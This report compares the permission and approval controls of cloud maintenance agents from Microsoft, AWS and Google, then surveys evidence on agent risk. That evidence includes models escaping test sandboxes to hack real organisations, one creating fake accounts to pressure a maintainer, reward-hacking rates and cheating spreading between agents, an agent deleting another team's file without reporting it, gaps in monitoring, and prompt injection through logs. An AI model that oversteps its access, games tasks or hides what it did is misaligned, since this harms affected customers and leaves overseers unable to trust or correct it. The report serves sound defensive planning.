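Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and the AWS DevOps Agent read a customer's logs and settings, look for the cause of a fault and propose a repair. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running.) Google's nearest equivalent, AI Operator, repairs Google's own services. It chooses the remedies, and a separate system called Actus carries them out.

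| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent | Google's AI Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity does it use? | Its own, or an Administrator's for a single operation | A role in the customer's account, narrowed to the approved operation | Its own, distinct from any engineer's |
| May it write by default? | Only with approval, unless the customer chooses Autonomous mode | No. The customer must add a role and turn on agent actions | Yes for minor incidents, through Actus |
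| Who approves? | An Administrator of the agent | An operator, for every write | Actus, and an engineer for critical operations |
| What bounds a bulk action? | The resource groups its identity can change | The approved operation and resources, and a list of supported operations | A list of remedies, and Actus's checks for risk and conflicts |
| How does someone stop or undo a run? | Refuse the action, change the mode or remove the permissions. Undoing a change takes another change | Reject the paused action or turn agent actions off. The operator has to undo some changes by hand | A "Red Button" pauses all agents' changes. Actus checks whether each remedy worked |

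The Azure agent has its own account, called a managed identity. Microsoft offers two levels of access for each resource group, a set of cloud resources that a company manages together. A Reader agent can only view the resources, while a Privileged agent can also act on them. If the agent lacks a permission, it can ask an Administrator to authorise one operation under her account, and Microsoft says the agent doesn't keep her permissions afterwards. This is on-behalf-of access, so it can't cover the 900-site job, which would need a managed identity with access to every site.

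Microsoft treats permission and approval as separate conditions, and an agent in Review mode needs both. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes an agent that drafts a fix for a faulty setting, then waits for a manager with the Administrator role to approve it. In Autonomous mode, the agent acts without asking for approval. Microsoft says a company chooses the mode for each incident response plan and each scheduled task. The company could let the agent restart one service without approval and require approval for everything else.

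The agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow, and Microsoft lists assigning roles as an example. An agent that can assign roles could increase its own access or another agent's, so a company should withhold that permission even from an agent it trusts with repairs. The agent can also investigate faults in a customer's AWS and Google Cloud accounts. Google Cloud connections start with read access, and a customer who chooses write access must also grant the necessary permissions in Google Cloud.

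### A repair on AWS

AWS waited longer before letting its agent change customers' resources. In December 2025 it advised customers to limit DevOps Agent to read-only permissions. In June 2026 it still listed as a defence against prompt injection that the agent could not change resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. On 25 August, AWS gave the agent the ability to make changes.

Takayama (2026) tested the new feature that week in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The feature stays off until the customer gives the agent a role for making changes and turns agent actions on. AWS's ready-made set of permissions for this role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, allows every operation on every resource, except in nine services that mostly manage accounts, identities and credentials. In those services, it allows only a few read-only operations.

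AWS calls these permissions a ceiling. When an operator approves a change, the agent receives temporary credentials with a second set of permissions, called a session policy, which covers only the approved operation and resources. The agent's effective permissions are

role's permissions ∩ session policy

AWS also keeps a list of supported operations, and a session policy can't contain any others.

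The approver's permissions don't appear in this formula because the credentials come from the role, so an operator could approve a change to a site that she can't open herself. This suits jobs that need more access than any one person has, but the company has to choose approvers as carefully as it would choose people to make the changes.

Takayama tried two repairs. In the first, he or she deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent found the cause and wrote a plan to restore the rule, but AWS blocked the repair because the operation wasn't on the supported list, even though the role allowed it. In the second, a missing network route had broken a connection. Adding a route was on the list, so the agent asked for approval, Takayama approved, and the application recovered. The list therefore restricts the agent in practice, even when its diagnosis is correct.

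Takayama both requested and approved the repair. This is reasonable in a demonstration, but a company that wants separation of duties has to make sure a different person approves it.

Even with approval, the agent won't delete resources such as servers, storage or databases, change the boundaries on its own permissions, or give a role to another program that might then act for it. AWS rules out deletion on the grounds that operators should delete things with their own credentials. This is sensible for most customers, but when a job needs more access than any one person has, no operator has credentials for all the deletions. The rule also makes changes harder to undo, because if an approved repair creates a server, the operator has to delete it by hand.

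Requiring approval for every write also limits bulk work in practice. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how a run pauses until someone approves or rejects the operation. If the removal job took 900 operations and an operator spent 30 seconds on each, she would need seven and a half hours. By then she would probably be approving everything, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment nearly were after 50 requests.

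AWS makes customers responsible for ensuring that its agent reads only data from trusted sources. A company that runs only its own software might be able to do this. A hosting company with 900 customers has logs containing text from all of them and from everyone who visits their sites, so it has to assume that some of what the agent reads is hostile.

### How AI companies watch their own agents

AI companies also have to control agents that work on the companies' own systems. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concerns the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents inside a company operate outside its control.

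Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes two kinds of control on agents inside the company. The first kind blocks actions before they happen, and includes reviews of proposed code, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) and classifiers that stop certain actions. The second is asynchronous monitoring, in which software examines what agents have done. This monitoring doesn't slow anyone down, so a company can apply it to far more work than people could approve, but it can only limit the consequences of an action that has already happened.

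The controls haven't covered everything. thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among Anthropic's disclosures, a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, but the case shows that even a company that specialises in AI safety can leave gaps in its monitoring.

The report's larger subject is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers and users don't want. Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from it is low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had rated this risk very low in February. Its argument has three main parts:

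1. The models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do serious harm without detection.
2. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
3. If a model is misaligned anyway, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

On the third part, Anthropic considers safeguards "likely" to work against misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to work against misalignment that is pervasive and undetected. The safeguards are therefore weakest where the company would most need them, so the argument depends heavily on the first two parts.

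### METR's review

METR reached a similar view of the safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

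METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and calls the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. METR says Anthropic removed nothing, and that the company's feedback led only to small changes, mostly in wording, and did not change any conclusions.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, it can rise as they become more capable, even if no one weakens a safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Safeguards that work against a capable model would be a more durable reason to give an agent access to 900 sites.

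Anthropic has responded partly by giving METR, an AI safety evaluator, the same system access as an employee. Abdullahi (2026) reported this in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, four days before METR published its review, which the reviewers had agreed to do under the older terms. Future reviews should therefore be able to check Anthropic's account against its systems, but employee-level access may still not be enough to inspect an agent that has more access than any employee.

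METR also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot exercise and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Companies therefore need to test their monitoring as they would test a backup.

### Agents that left their test environments

The clearest examples of agents going beyond their limits come from cybersecurity tests, where companies ask models to break into systems built for the purpose. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to a test. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot also had models leave their tests.

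Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models therefore had some reason to think that their targets weren't real.

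Anthropic searched for these cases after the event by scanning transcripts, the records of what its models had done. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a group of transcripts that staff later found while gathering material for METR. Those contained a fourth incident, from January, which nobody had noticed for seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude's review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

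Most hosting companies couldn't search on that scale, but they can keep records good enough to search later. The January incident shows how long a problem can last if the first search is in the wrong place. If an agent had damaged customers' data then, a company that kept backups for only three months would have had none from before the damage.

A fifth case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.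 Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

These tests are a poor guide to how often a maintenance agent would overstep, because the models were asked to hack and both Anthropic and the institute had turned off safeguards that limit such behaviour in released products. They are better evidence of what restrains an agent. In Anthropic's four cases, the network allowed more than the instructions did, and the models went as far as the network allowed.

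### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, includes a test closer to ordinary work. It measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that appears to complete a task without doing it properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan writes the scenarios and keeps them private so that models can't learn them during training.

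*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, which is close to maintenance work, an agent was asked to free space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

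| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

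Models from the same company differ nearly as much as models from different companies. Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a board learns very little from knowing that an agent uses Gemini.

Small differences mean less because the estimates come from so few scenarios. The true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Vulnerability to prompt injection also matters. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting it, so the agent least likely to cheat may not be the hardest to hijack.

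Even a low rate of cheating is a problem across many sites. If each of the 900 removals gave an agent as much reason to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios did, an agent that cheated 0.8% of the time would do so on about seven sites, and one that cheated 4.1% of the time on about 37. The real numbers could be much lower, because an agent has little reason to cheat when a removal goes smoothly. Gray Swan didn't test agents with privileged access to many customers' systems. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

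Agents that work together may cheat more than agents tested alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on a different task where they could not see teammates' work, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

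In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. If the 18 helpers on the removal job shared notes, one that found a quick but destructive method could spread it to the rest, even if a reviewer had refused it. This is another reason to start the work on each site with an empty context, although doing so also prevents helpers from sharing good solutions.

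### Collections of accidents

Accident reports show what agents have done outside the invented situations used in tests. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage in business systems without any attacker. Cyera sells data security products, including one for controlling agents, so it benefits if companies worry about such accidents.

Cyera selected its 188 cases by outcome, so they can show that agents cause damage without an attacker, but not how often. The cases might come from a million runs or a billion. They also aren't limited to privileged maintenance, so they can't show whether an agent with access to every tenant is more dangerous than one with access to a single laptop.

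METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes an incident only if the agent clearly acted against its user's intention, so it has only 44 cases. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its scope and did something to conceal it. An incident in which an agent deleted a database because of a misunderstanding could belong in Cyera's collection but not in METR's.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports from public posts, mainly on sites where programmers discuss their work. A language model classified about 17% of the reports as describing destructive actions and 1.4% as describing misuse of credentials. It rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than a success. Still, the ratings suggest that most complaints about agents concern annoyances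 and a small share involve serious losses.

### Read-only access or earned authority

Companies draw different conclusions from this evidence. One is to keep agents read-only in live systems, as AWS did until August and Microsoft still does for the devices in its cloud network. Another is to let agents do more as their track record grows. Microsoft advises customers of the Azure agent to start in Review mode and switch to Autonomous once they are confident in how it handles a type of problem.

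The argument for read-only access is that it works whatever the agent's motives, skill or instructions. The best evidence is the contrast between Microsoft's network agents, which made no unauthorised writes in eight months, and the agents that destroyed live data at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, where nothing prevented the deletion. Read-only access also stops mistakes from compounding. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer whom TechTarget quotes, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then take further actions based on it that make matters worse.

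Agents with read-only access can still expose what they read. AWS says that DevOps Agent doesn't remove personal information from its summaries, and recommends that customers remove it from their logs first. A job that needs more access than any one person has also requires some program with write permission, even if the agent has none.

Supporters of earned authority point out that human approval, the usual alternative, often fails, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. TheNote's *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, which summarises an argument about the Azure agent, accepts that people should review irreversible actions but argues that too many approvals hinder the work. It assumes that every agent will eventually make a mistake, so it recommends that companies make more actions safe enough for an agent to take alone. The best evidence that this can work is Google's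 AI Operator, which already handles minor incidents alone. But its record doesn't include an error rate and is partly due to Actus, which checks every remedy.

Much of the disagreement is about what a good record proves. In Review mode, approvals are the easiest thing to count. Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals, 10 of them harmful, and its Administrators refuse about 14% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did. They would refuse one or two. If they approved everything else, the agent's approval rate would be at least 99%, although only 95% of its proposals were safe. A company that wants to grant authority based on an agent's record therefore has to track what happened after each change, including damage that appeared weeks later.

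An agent's record under supervision may also not carry over to unsupervised work. In its risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. An agent that behaves well partly because it detects a test, or because it has to ask before acting, might behave differently in Autonomous mode. Read-only access avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on predicting what the agent will do.

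How far an agent's record justifies giving it more authority depends on the job. The case is strongest for frequent, reversible repairs, such as restarting a service. It is weakest for rare jobs that affect every customer, because the company has few runs to judge by. AWS requires approval for every write, however good the agent's record. Microsoft lets each customer decide whether to give the agent more authority, though the customer may have seen only a few dozen of its repairs.
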